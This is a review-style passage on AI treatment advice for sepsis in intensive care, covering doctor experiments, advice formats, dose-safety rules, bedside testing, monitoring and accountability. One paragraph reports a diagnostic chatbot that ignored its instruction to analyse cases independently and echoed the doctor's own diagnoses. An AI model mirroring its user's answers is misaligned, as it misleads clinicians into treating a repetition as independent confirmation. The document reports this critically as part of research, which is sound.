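A second study looked at what doctors do with explanations when the advice is dangerous. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, put 19 intensive care doctors through a simulation of the same design as the London experiment with 38 doctors. The participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked. Four explanations appeared on the screen around each recommendation:

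- how much better the program rated this dose than the alternatives
- how the dose would change the predicted risk of death
- which measurements had counted most
- which past patients had most influenced the program's training

Unsafe advice made the doctors examine the screen more closely. Their eyes rested on it an average of 962 times per case, compared with 704 for safe advice. Nearly all of the extra glances were at the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 glances with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small for a study of 19 doctors to distinguish from chance. The doctors seem to have recognised the dangerous doses from the numbers alone.

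The doctors would have gained little by reading the explanations further, because the researchers showed the same four for a given patient whether the dose was safe or unsafe. The study gives no evidence that doctors turn to explanations when a dose alarms them, but the explanations didn't vary with the dose, so it does not rule out that a good explanation would help. The earlier warning about asking users for their opinion also applies here, because the doctors rated the explanations at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

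### A program that does worse in complex cases

Doctors most want help with patients who have several illnesses or conflicting test results. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked whether a program's advice was good for such patients, then gave that advice to doctors.

Their program is simpler than the AI Clinician. For each patient, it finds the 100 most similar moments in past records, groups them by the treatment doctors gave, and recommends the treatment with the lowest in-hospital death rate. It chooses from 12 treatments, which combine four fluid options (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic, which removes fluid through the kidneys) with three vasopressor options (none, one or several).

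The method has two weaknesses. A hundred cases divided among 12 treatments leaves about eight each, so a single death can change the ranking. Doctors also withdraw vasopressors from patients who are getting better, which makes using none look safe. The paper's sample screen recommends stopping fluid and weaning the patient off all vasopressors. The researchers compared patients at a similar level of organ failure, which reduces this bias but may not remove it.

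The researchers compared the program's policy with doctors' actual treatment of 6,928 past patients, using weighted importance sampling, the scoring method behind the AI Clinician's results. On average, the program scored 2.97 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61) on a scale that gives 15 points for survival and −15 for death, with small adjustments for organ function along the way. If the whole difference came from survival, it would mean roughly ten fewer deaths per 100 patients. A benefit that large is hard to believe, which is another reason to be wary of this kind of score.

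The program's advantage over the doctors disappeared in complex cases. The program scored 2.98 points below the doctors for patients with abnormal results in at least five body systems or types of test, and 1.43 points below for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. Neither shortfall was statistically significant, so the program may have been worse than the doctors in these cases or merely no better. But its performance relative to the doctors was significantly worse in each group than in other patients. Severe illness alone did not seem to cause the problem, since the program's estimated advantage was almost as large in patients with severe organ failure as overall.

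The program also disagreed with doctors more often in complex cases. It matched their vasopressor decisions 90.5% of the time overall, but 81.8% when the plausible treatments differed widely. Doctors would therefore get surprising advice from it more often in the cases where it was least reliable.

### One recommendation or several options

Sivaraman and colleagues then tested whether the format of the advice could protect doctors from its faults. In late 2025, 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments for written cases based on real, complex patients with sepsis. Most worked in academic hospitals, and more than 90% had at least five years' experience in intensive care. Each physician worked through four to six cases and received advice on all but one, chosen at random.

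The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of three advice formats. Some saw the single treatment with the lowest predicted death rate, others saw two or three options to consider, and the rest saw one to three options to avoid. They expected the two less directive formats to make doctors think for themselves, because a list of options leaves the choice open and a warning doesn't propose any treatment.

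To judge the decisions, five intensive care specialists rated every possible treatment for each patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the program's advice. When their ratings of a treatment were far apart, they discussed it until they agreed. A doctor's choice counted as optimal if no other treatment for that patient had a higher rating.

| What the doctor saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the advice |
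|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format differed significantly from having no advice. The single recommendation came closest, but its lead of nine percentage points over no advice was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. It did significantly better than advice on which options to avoid, but not significantly better than advice on which options to consider.

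Even the significant result needs some caution. The researchers had planned to compare the full seven-point ratings, but changed to the share of optimal choices because it was easier to interpret. On the planned measure, the single recommendation only just beat options to avoid. All the figures also depend on how five experts rated treatments for patients described on paper. The unaided doctors, most of whom rated themselves experts in treating sepsis, chose between them an average of nearly eight different treatments for the same patient, so another panel might have rated some treatments differently.

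The study therefore does not show that the program improves sepsis care. Its most interesting finding is that doctors who saw one poor recommendation chose far better treatment than it advised, and apparently did no worse than if they had seen no recommendation.

The less directive formats still influenced doctors. A list restricts attention to the treatments on it. Doctors who saw options to consider chose a listed treatment 38.5% of the time, while unaided doctors chose the same treatments 15.6% of the time. This increase was not significantly smaller when the list was poor. When the program wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of doctors choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

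Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation is quick to read, which leaves doctors more time to think about the patient. A few comments support this. One doctor reported thinking longer about the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Another found it frustrating "to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". But only seven doctors wrote that the program had made them think harder, five of them in the group with one recommendation.

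Lists of treatments to avoid may have performed poorly because most of the warnings gave doctors no new information. Without advice, doctors chose the listed treatments only about 10% of the time. The comparison may therefore be weak evidence about whether directive advice is better.

### Adapting the advice

The researchers tried to explain how doctors did so much better than the recommendation. They placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other, and measured how far each doctor's choice was from the program's. The simplified grid below uses the case of the woman with sepsis and assumes the program recommends no more fluid and no vasopressor.

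| | Diuretic | No fluid | Up to 1 litre | More than 1 litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | Adjacent | **Recommended** | Adjacent | Further away |
| One vasopressor | Further away | Adjacent | Further away | Further away |
| Several vasopressors | Further away | Further away | Further away | Further away |

Her doctor had planned to give another litre of fluid. The recommendation prompts the doctor to reconsider her weak heart and agree that she should have no more fluid, but her blood pressure is so low that she needs a vasopressor. The doctor therefore stops the fluid and starts noradrenaline, a plan one square below the recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". The recommendation changed the doctor's plan, although the doctor did not follow it.

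Something similar seems to have happened in the experiment. One case described a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia who was already on noradrenaline and whose blood pressure was falling. Doctors who saw the single recommendation were 18 percentage points more likely than unaided doctors to add a vasopressor without giving fluid, a plan close to the recommended one. In the case of a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, they were 24 points more likely to plan to start a vasopressor only if fluid failed. The program could not have recommended that plan, because none of its 12 treatments was conditional.

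In cases with poor advice, the share of doctors choosing an adjacent plan rose from 25.5% without advice to 38.8% with the single recommendation. In cases with good advice, it fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The rise on its own could be due to chance, but the contrast between the two kinds of case was clear. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

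This partly answers a question left open by the earlier experiment with 24 clinicians, in which the largest group negotiated with the program but it was unclear whether their patients would have benefited. It does not show that doctors recognised the bad advice. They chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, up from 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. Some doctors chose a worse plan because they followed the program, while others used it to find a better one.

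The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it is based on only six patients. In the cases with poor advice, a better treatment often happened to be next to the recommended one on the grid. If the best treatment had been in the opposite corner, a doctor who moved towards the recommendation would have moved away from the best treatment. In the London simulation, some doctors refused an extreme vasopressor dose but may likewise have moved towards it. Moving towards a recommendation without accepting it can be sensible adaptation or partial over-reliance, depending on where the right treatment is.

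A trial that records only whether doctors accepted the advice cannot distinguish between these. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that even a wrong diagnosis might lead a doctor to order a test that helps the patient. To find out whether partial use helps, researchers have to judge the final decision by the patient's outcome or, as here, by expert opinion.

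### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make doctors commit to a plan before the program shows its own. Hospitals used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to interrupt hasty thinking before current medical AI existed, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the same principle to advice from software. They argued that people rarely examine each explanation they receive and instead form a general impression of the program's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve.

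In their experiment, 199 people online were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. In one version of the task, participants chose first and could then revise their choice. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in a third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Taken together, these versions reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

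The task is very different from intensive care, but the dislike matters because a hospital that let its doctors choose the version of a program they found most pleasant might end up with the one that protects them least.

A trial published in 2026 tested whether doctors should see a chatbot's opinion before or after giving their own, though for diagnosis outside intensive care. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a chatbot based on GPT-4. One group saw the chatbot's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, and could then revise. In both groups, the chatbot could also produce a table that compared the two opinions and criticised each diagnosis. Specialists scored the answers without knowing their source.

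Doctors scored 75% on average before getting help from AI. Those who saw the chatbot's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82% after revising it. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

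The chatbot's accuracy may explain this apparent evidence against committing first. On its own it averaged 87%, better than the doctors, so anything that pulled them towards its answers tended to raise their scores. Committing first is meant to help when the program is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it reduces how often doctors follow wrong advice from 60% to 40%, but also reduces how often they follow right advice from 95% to 90%. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision and rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one, the two effects cancel out when the program is right 80% of the time. Committing first then does more harm than good if the program is right more often than that, and helps if it is right less often.

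By that reasoning, a program like the one Sivaraman and colleagues tested is a good candidate for having doctors decide on treatment before they see its advice, at least in complex cases. No experiment on sepsis treatment has compared deciding before seeing the advice with deciding after. Festor and colleagues had their doctors prescribe before seeing the program's dose, but no group saw the dose first, so the simulation cannot show how much the order helped.

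The trial also found that the chatbot did not always analyse cases independently, although the researchers had told it to do so before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases where it had received those answers, its own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, while a comparable match occurred in only 3% of cases where it had not. Although committing first had protected the doctor's independence, the chatbot's agreement was partly a repetition of the doctor's own answers and therefore weaker confirmation than it appeared.

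Developers can prevent this by having the chatbot finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's. A dose recommender that uses only the patient's record would not have access to the doctor's plan unless the doctor had already entered the new order.

### Doctor and program together

The two experiments that scored decisions had different results on whether a doctor using a program does better than the doctor or the program alone.

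| | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment, one recommendation (Sivaraman and colleagues) | 47.1% | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Diagnosis (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |

The scores measure different things, so only the order within each row is informative. In sepsis, the doctors added a great deal to a weak program. In diagnosis, the chatbot helped the doctors, but there is no sign that they improved on it. They scored slightly lower than the chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the cases in which doctors gave their own answer first, their final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 after they saw the chatbot's opinion and got worse in 12.

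Other medical studies have also had mixed results. A review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about 227 radiologists who interpreted chest X-rays. An AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on one measure, but its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight.

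Everett and colleagues credit their better result to the way the chatbot compared the two opinions, since an earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary chatbot found no significant benefit. That may be right, but the doctors in the newer trial were also more used to such tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

Rajpurkar's team found that combining clinician and AI worked best when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made results worse. Rajpurkar proposed showing AI advice only when clinicians are unsure. That rule could backfire for sepsis, because doctors are most likely to be unsure about complex patients, for whom Sivaraman and colleagues' program lost its advantage. The rule would also need to require good grounds for the program's advice, such as plenty of similar past patients for each treatment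 it compares. Sivaraman and colleagues similarly suggest that the program could mark complex cases on the screen and present its advice on them differently.

### The time it takes

Most of these designs require more time or effort from doctors. In the diagnosis trial, doctors who committed to their own answer first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds and made it statistically significant. On the typical German morning round, which allows 4.3 minutes per patient, 92 seconds would take up more than a third of the visit. In the unit with 72 recommendations a day, an extra 92 seconds for each would add up to 110 minutes. The 30-second wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested would add 36 minutes a day in that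 unit.

These sums probably overstate the time that committing first adds, because choosing a dose takes less time than diagnosing a difficult case. The doctors in the 2023 prescribing experiment needed about 83 seconds to set both doses without advice, and those in the 2026 sepsis experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case. More importantly, a doctor who intends to think about the dose anyway loses only the few seconds it takes to enter a plan and compare it with the program's. The added time matters mainly to a hospital that bought the program so that doctors would not have to work out each dose themselves. It is unclear whether AI saves time at all. Wang and colleagues could combine only three studies, and the plausible range ran from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost.

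The timing of the advice also matters. *Over-Relying on Reliance* warns that advice shown after a clinician has entered an order may be superfluous in practice, even if clinicians paid attention to it in an experiment. By then the nurse may already be changing the pump, and the doctor may be with another patient. If a program shows its advice only after the doctor has entered a plan, that step therefore needs to come before the order goes through, which adds a screen at a busy moment.

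A unit could limit the extra time by asking for the doctor's plan only once a day for each patient, on the morning round. For 12 patients, an extra 92 seconds each would come to about 18 minutes. It could also ask before any large change that is hard to reverse, such as another litre of fluid, as long as the patient can safely wait. Small adjustments to noradrenaline, which are easy to correct, could go ahead without this step. If the patient's blood pressure is collapsing, the doctor should be able to skip the step.

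## Testing and limiting a system before it advises at the bedside

Any safeguard that relies on the doctor's attention can fail on a busy night. Developers can also limit a program so that it gives dangerous advice less often, and hospitals can test it in stages before anyone acts on its recommendations. These measures help even when the doctor accepts the program's advice without checking it.

### Rules against obvious mistakes

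In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues, again including Komorowski, searched the AI Clinician's advice for dangerous doses. They used AMLAS, a safety engineering method that links each way a system could cause harm to a requirement the software must meet.

Nobody knows the right dose for most patients with sepsis, but specialists can agree that some doses are dangerous. With their help, the team chose four hazards, in which a patient receives too little or too much treatment, and turned each into a rule that a computer can check. The rules include central venous pressure, which is the pressure in the large veins near the heart. A low value suggests that the patient is short of fluid, but it is an unreliable sign.

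| Hazard | What counts as unsafe | Decision points with a patient at risk | How often doctors then did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | Mean arterial pressure below 55, no vasopressor and at most 20 millilitres of fluid an hour | 2.9% | 54% |
| Blood pressure pushed too high | Pressure above 95 and a vasopressor dose above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 12.1% | 2.5% |
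| Shortage of fluid left untreated | Pressure of 55 or below, central venous pressure of 5 or below and no fluid | Under 0.1% | 54% |
| Fluid overload made worse | Pressure of 75 or above, central venous pressure of 15 or above, over 10 litres accumulated and more than 240 millilitres an hour | 1.0% | 37% |

Some of the doctors' apparently alarming decisions were probably deliberate. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were less sick, and may have tolerated it because the patient was otherwise well. Some dying patients probably remained in the data although the team had tried to exclude them. A patient with bleeding around the brain may also need unusually high blood pressure. Giving too much fluid looks more like a bad habit, because doctors were more likely to give large volumes when urine output was low. McMullan and Silversides had warned against misreading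 low urine output in this way.

The team then added a penalty to the reward, which had depended only on survival. The penalty subtracted 30 points whenever a decision in the training records broke one of the four rules. Death and survival are 200 points apart on the original scale, so 30 points are equal to a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival, ignoring the discount. After retraining, the program should therefore choose an unsafe dose only if it estimates that the dose improves the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points.

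The change had a small effect. Doctors made an unsafe decision at 21,489 of the 984,269 decision points, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079 and the retrained version at 18,929. The retrained version's total is 12% lower than the doctors' but only 6% lower than the original's. It would still have given unsafe advice about once in every 52 decisions. In the 12-patient unit with 72 recommendations a day, that would be more than one unsafe recommendation a day, although some of the doses might be justified for reasons missing from the records.

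This may be partly because the AI Clinician gives the same advice for every patient in the same state. If the retrained version kept the original states, a patient with a pressure of 54 could share a state with others at 60. The penalty could change the dose for the whole group, but the program could not change it only for the patient the rule describes.

A stricter safeguard would be to check every recommendation and withhold any that these rules define as unsafe. A doctor could still prescribe the dose for a patient who needs it, such as the one with bleeding around the brain.

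Penalties and blocks don't help with hazards that nobody has written down. Festor and colleagues name several that they did not include, such as giving fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid on the lungs. The woman with sepsis has a weak heart and a blood pressure of 58, and has already been given 2.1 litres of fluid. Advising another litre over four hours would break none of the four rules, because she has not accumulated ten litres and her pressure is low. Advising neither fluid nor a vasopressor would also pass, because her pressure is just above 55. The team tested a range of thresholds, since there is no agreed point at which blood pressure becomes too low.

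Festor and colleagues also argue that the safer version performs nearly as well. In their off-policy evaluation, the original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. Some of the drop is expected, because the score now includes the penalties. But these figures are even harder to believe than the earlier ones. If they use the original scale, a score of 0 would mean that half of the doctors' patients died, whereas the death rate was 22.5% when Komorowski and colleagues checked their model against the records. The count of broken rules is better evidence, because it does not depend on guessing what would have happened to the patients.

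### How unsafe advice reaches a patient

A dangerous dose reaches the patient when the program recommends it and nobody stops it:

Chance of a dangerous dose = chance that the advice is unsafe × chance that nobody stops unsafe advice

Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them (2%) are unsafe, and doctors fail to stop 15% of those 20. Three dangerous doses then reach patients. The table shows the effect two safeguards would have.

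| Safeguard | Unsafe recommendations | Share that nobody stops | Dangerous doses given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor only | 20 | 15% | 3 |
| Dose limits that block half of the unsafe advice | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| A pharmacist who catches a third of what doctors miss | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Dose limits and pharmacist | 10 | 10% | 1 |

A unit can also reduce the harm from each mistake without making mistakes rarer. For instance, the software could cap how much a single recommendation can change a dose and require staff to reassess the patient before the next change.

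These calculations are too optimistic if the program and the doctors make mistakes with the same patients. In the next example, also invented, one case in ten is hard.

| | Routine cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe recommendations | 9 (1%) | 11 (11%) | 20 (2%) |
| Chance that doctors miss unsafe advice | 10% | 60% | 15% on average |
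| Dangerous doses given | 0.9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

A hospital that tested its doctors on an ordinary mix of patients would find that they missed 15% of unsafe advice. Since 2% of the program's advice is unsafe, the hospital would expect three dangerous doses per 1,000 recommendations, but the true number is 7.5. The estimate is too low because the 15% is an average across all patients, while most of the unsafe advice concerns hard cases, where doctors miss more of it. To get the right number, the hospital would have to measure how often doctors miss the mistakes the program makes.

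In the complex sepsis cases that Sivaraman and colleagues tested, the AI program's advice and the unaided doctors' choices were each suboptimal more often than not, but doctors who saw the advice often chose something better.

Overlapping failures also make some safeguards less useful than they look. If dose limits in the invented example blocked eight of the nine unsafe recommendations in routine cases and none in hard ones, unsafe advice would fall by 40%, from 20 to 12. But doctors would give only 11% fewer dangerous doses, 6.7 instead of 7.5, because they would have caught most of the blocked advice anyway. If the program instead gave no advice in hard cases, its advice would lead to only 0.9 dangerous doses. However, doctors would lose its help with the patients they find most difficult, and would still make their own mistakes. The program would also have to recognise hard cases. It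 might be able to do so with an estimate of its own uncertainty, which Festor and colleagues suggest adding.

### From past records to live patients

Checking a program's advice against past records is the least expensive way to find unsafe recommendations, and it puts no patient at risk. But the records cannot show whether patients would have done better if doctors had followed the advice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* therefore treats most output from such programs as hypotheses, and calls for safety tests on current patients before doctors use the programs to guide treatment.

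The usual next step is shadow mode, in which the program runs on live patient data but the treating team does not see its output. This can reveal practical faults, such as a blood test result that arrives two hours late. It also tests the program on current patients, which matters for the AI Clinician because its training records end in 2012.

Its developers planned such a study, known as XP1, in two British hospital groups. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* sets out a plan for 15 patients. The researchers would compare the doses the program recommended with those that doctors gave, and later show the recommendations to clinicians. The ethics committee gave its approval in January 2022, according to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*.

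A study of 15 patients is large enough to test a computer connection but too small to establish safety. If each patient received 18 recommendations over 72 hours, the study would produce 270. A program that gave unsafe advice 1% of the time would have about a 7% chance of giving none in 270 independent recommendations (0.99 to the power of 270). The real chance would be higher, because recommendations for the same patient tend to be safe or unsafe together.

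The study also excluded patients who were not receiving full active treatment or who were likely to die within a day. This is reasonable for a first test, but a program built to maximise survival could give its most inappropriate advice for these patients. A hospital that used the program more widely would need a way to keep it from advising on them.

The team planned to display the advice at the bedside in another study. According to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, the program would run in real time on dedicated computers in four ICUs, where doctors would evaluate it. The target was 64 participants, which seems to include both patients and doctors. Only experienced doctors could take part, so the results would not have shown how junior doctors respond to the advice. The team left nurses for later studies.

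Neither study appears to have led to published results. Imperial College London last updated XP2's registration in February 2023, when it expected the study to finish that June. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, now lists XP2's status as "unknown", which means that the study has passed its planned end date and nobody has confirmed its status for two years. A 2025 copy of XP1's registration still listed it as enrolling, although XP2's registration describes XP1 as if it had already taken place. Small feasibility studies often remain unpublished, so the lack of results doesn't mean that the tests went badly. But eight years after the AI Clinician appeared, the public evidence about it still comes from past records and simulations.

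Even successful studies of this size could not have shown whether the program saves lives. In the registration for XP1, the developers estimated that it could reduce deaths by a relative 10%, which would lower a death rate of 30% to 27%. A randomised trial would need about 7,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. XP2 was meant to prepare for a large trial, but even its registration does not give the size of that trial.

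### A Turing test for treatment plans

Researchers in Pennsylvania have proposed another test that a program could take before it advises on real patients. In *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues (2025) describe AVA, a program that recommends treatment for patients on ventilators who have both sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. Their test is named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human.

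The researchers plan to recruit 350 critical care clinicians from six American hospitals. Each will read nine cases based on real patients, each with a treatment plan. The plan will be randomly chosen to be either AVA's or the one the patient's own clinicians carried out, and the participant has to say which it is. AVA passes if participants do hardly better than guessing. The researchers will use an equivalence test, which requires evidence that accuracy is close to 50%. An ordinary test could let AVA pass because the study was too small to detect a difference. They will also ask participants whether each plan seems safe and appropriate. They expected to have results in 2026.

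Passing the Turing test would show that AVA's plans usually look like something a clinician might order, which would be useful because odd-looking advice can make clinicians lose faith in a program. It would not show that the plans are good, since a program that had learned doctors' bad habits would also look convincingly human. Festor and colleagues point out in the paper on their London simulation that a program meant to improve on usual care must sometimes recommend something clinicians would not have done. Such a program might fail the test because its advice was better.

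AVA could also pass the test despite producing a dangerous plan. If participants always recognised one absurd plan out of AVA's nine but guessed about everything else, their overall accuracy would be about 53%, which could still count as a pass. The safety questions might reveal that plan. But if AVA gave dangerous advice to one patient in 100, there would be a 91% chance that the nine cases included no dangerous advice. The test is therefore better at finding common faults than rare ones.

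### Do patients do better?

Only a randomised trial can show whether using a program improves outcomes, and few have taken place. In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) searched the literature up to November 2025 and found ten trials, with about 100,000 patients in total. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised decision support.

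In eight trials, the AI system improved at least one measure of the care process, such as earlier recognition of deterioration, closer adherence to a protocol or more stable vital signs. Only two reported fewer deaths. One tested a model that predicts sepsis, and the other tested an early-warning system based on machine learning. Most of the trials found no consistent benefit in patients' outcomes.

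Both systems linked to fewer deaths make predictions, so their results are not evidence for letting a program choose doses. A warning can help just by bringing a doctor to the bedside sooner, but a dose recommender advises a doctor who is already attending to the patient, and it has to be right about what the doctor should do next.

The gap between eight trials and two also suggests caution about measures of the care process. If a protocol has little effect on survival, doctors can follow it more closely without saving more lives. Stable vital signs do not guarantee survival either, as Komorowski and colleagues had argued.

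Munoz and colleagues found that many trials gave incomplete information about the data behind the program, its version and how clinicians used it. A hospital that does not know which version was tested cannot tell whether it is buying the same one. If a trial with a disappointing result does not report how clinicians used the program, readers cannot tell whether the advice was bad or doctors ignored good advice.

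The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* describes a planned randomised trial of ChatGPT-5, a general chatbot, in about 1,000 adults, starting at two community hospitals in Massachusetts. For half of the patients, doctors would receive the chatbot's likely diagnoses and treatment recommendations when the patient was admitted to intensive care. The doctors would then complete a short questionnaire about whether the advice was useful and had changed anything. For the other patients, the chatbot might analyse the case, but the doctors would not see its answer. At the end of May 2026, the trial had not begun to enrol patients.

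The trial's main outcome is the number of medical errors in up to seven days of intensive care, judged by reviewers who do not know which patients were treated with the chatbot's help. Deaths within 90 days are a secondary outcome. With 500 patients in each group and a death rate of 30%, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in deaths only if it were at least about eight percentage points, which is far larger than most treatments achieve. Doctors may also treat patients in both groups and apply what they learn from the chatbot to patients in the group without it, which would make its effect look smaller. By the time the results appear, hospitals may be using a different model.

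### Monitoring, overrides and the off switch

A program that does well in a trial can perform worse afterwards if a laboratory changes its equipment, doctors adopt a new guideline, or the developer updates the software. In *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, Cecconi, Greco and colleagues (2025) warn that models can fail when hospitals use them at a different time or place. The paper's 22 experts reached their recommendations through discussion, without formal voting or grading of evidence.

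They want hospitals to set up AI committees to oversee safe use, and boards of clinicians, patients, ethicists and technical experts to review how programs behave in critical care. They also expect regulators to enforce standards for monitoring programs already in use. HealthExec's *AI in the ICU* quotes their call for continuous evaluation of models that change as they take in new data, since most American approvals are based on an assessment of a fixed version.

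*The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) deals with a narrower task, judging what a chatbot or similar program has written about a patient. Forty-two experts voted on its contents. The resulting 21 items cover, for example, whether the advice is accurate, makes uncertainty clear, suits the patient's values and identifies what is urgent. All 42 experts considered accuracy necessary, but patient-centred care was among the items with the least agreement. No patients or relatives took part in developing the framework.

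A clinician could use IMPACT to score a chatbot's recommendation for the woman with sepsis. If the chatbot recommended more fluid without mentioning her weak heart, it would lose points for failing to weigh benefits against harms. But nobody has yet shown that advice with high scores leads to better outcomes. The framework also doesn't require hospitals to monitor a program over time, to record when doctors override it, or to have the power to switch it off. *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts of AI-Powered Clinician Tools* presents a separate, similarly named framework that covers monitoring, governance and accountability, though for medicine in general.

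An AI committee would need a record of overrides. For each recommendation, the log should contain the data the program used, its version, the advice, what the doctor ordered and, for an override, a brief reason. If several doctors reject advice to give fluid because ultrasound scans show fluid on the lungs, the committee can ask the developer to add scan results or stop the program from advising on such patients. A note that the patient would not want the treatment points to a problem with the program's reward.

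If the override rate falls from 30% to 10% over a year, the program may have improved, or doctors may have stopped checking its advice. To find out which, specialists would have to review some of the recommendations that doctors accepted. They should concentrate on hard cases, which in the invented example accounted for 6.6 of the 7.5 dangerous doses that reached patients. An override log would contain none of those doses, because doctors had accepted them.

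The committee also needs to decide in advance when a unit should switch the program off and who can do it. A faulty overnight update could affect every patient in the unit before the committee next meets, so the senior doctor or nurse on duty should be able to stop the advice at once. The committee can decide later whether to restore it.

Switching the program off protects patients only if staff can manage without it. A unit could run without the program for one day a month, so that doctors keep choosing doses themselves. The committee could also use those days to check whether prescribing had become slower or less safe since the program arrived.

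## Who answers for a decision made with AI advice

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that it may be unfair to blame the doctor when a harmful dose recommended by an AI gets past every safeguard, even though the doctor could have refused the advice. They use the AI Clinician as their example. They discuss moral accountability, or who deserves blame, and leave aside legal liability; a person can have either without the other.

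### Control and understanding

Many philosophers think a person deserves blame for an action only if they had control over it and sufficiently understood what they were doing and the likely consequences. The idea goes back to Aristotle. Recklessness and negligence are not excuses, so a doctor who never read a program's instructions could not plead ignorance of its limits.

Habli and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician weakens both conditions. The doctor controls whether the patient receives the dose but cannot change how the program interprets the data. For instance, some fluid losses never reach the electronic record, and the program could recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much. It might treat a wildly abnormal blood test as accurate when a doctor would suspect a faulty sample. It also ignores the patient's earlier states, so it could recommend abrupt changes in vasopressor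 dose that go against usual practice.

The doctor can't fully trace how the program got from the data to the dose, and often its designers can't either. Best practice in sepsis is also unsettled and changing, which makes a wrong dose harder to recognise.

The doctor could always have refused the advice, and Habli and colleagues accept that doctors meet both conditions, control and understanding, for the final choice. But they think the program adds little if doctors take the time to form their own opinion, and that doctors who accept its advice blindly have even less control and understanding.

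A program can help a doctor who has already formed an opinion, for example by making them reconsider a habit of giving fluid whenever urine output falls. A doctor who quickly checks the program's advice can also catch an absurd dose, but is much less likely to catch a plausible mistake. The blame a doctor deserves should therefore depend on what a careful doctor could have noticed in the time available.

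Suppose the program recommends another litre of fluid for the woman with sepsis, the doctor agrees, and her lungs fill with fluid. This could have several causes.

| Cause of the harmful dose | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The doctor ignored a scan that already showed fluid on her lungs | The doctor |
| The screen presented a two-hour-old blood pressure as current | The developer and the hospital, which connected the program to its records |
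| The program had learned a bad habit from past treatment | The developer |
| The unit had too few doctors to check the advice | The hospital's managers |

Habli and colleagues want to include developers and safety engineers when assessing who is accountable, but say that they don't fully meet the traditional conditions for moral responsibility either. Developers cannot specify every situation in an ICU in advance, and safety engineers struggle to assess a program that changes how the unit works once staff start using it. Habli and colleagues conclude that the traditional idea of moral responsibility needs updating.

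This conclusion risks giving everyone involved an excuse. Making each party answer for a particular task would reduce that risk. The developer could answer for finding and disclosing the program's limits, the hospital for the data connection and staffing, and the doctor for examining the patient.

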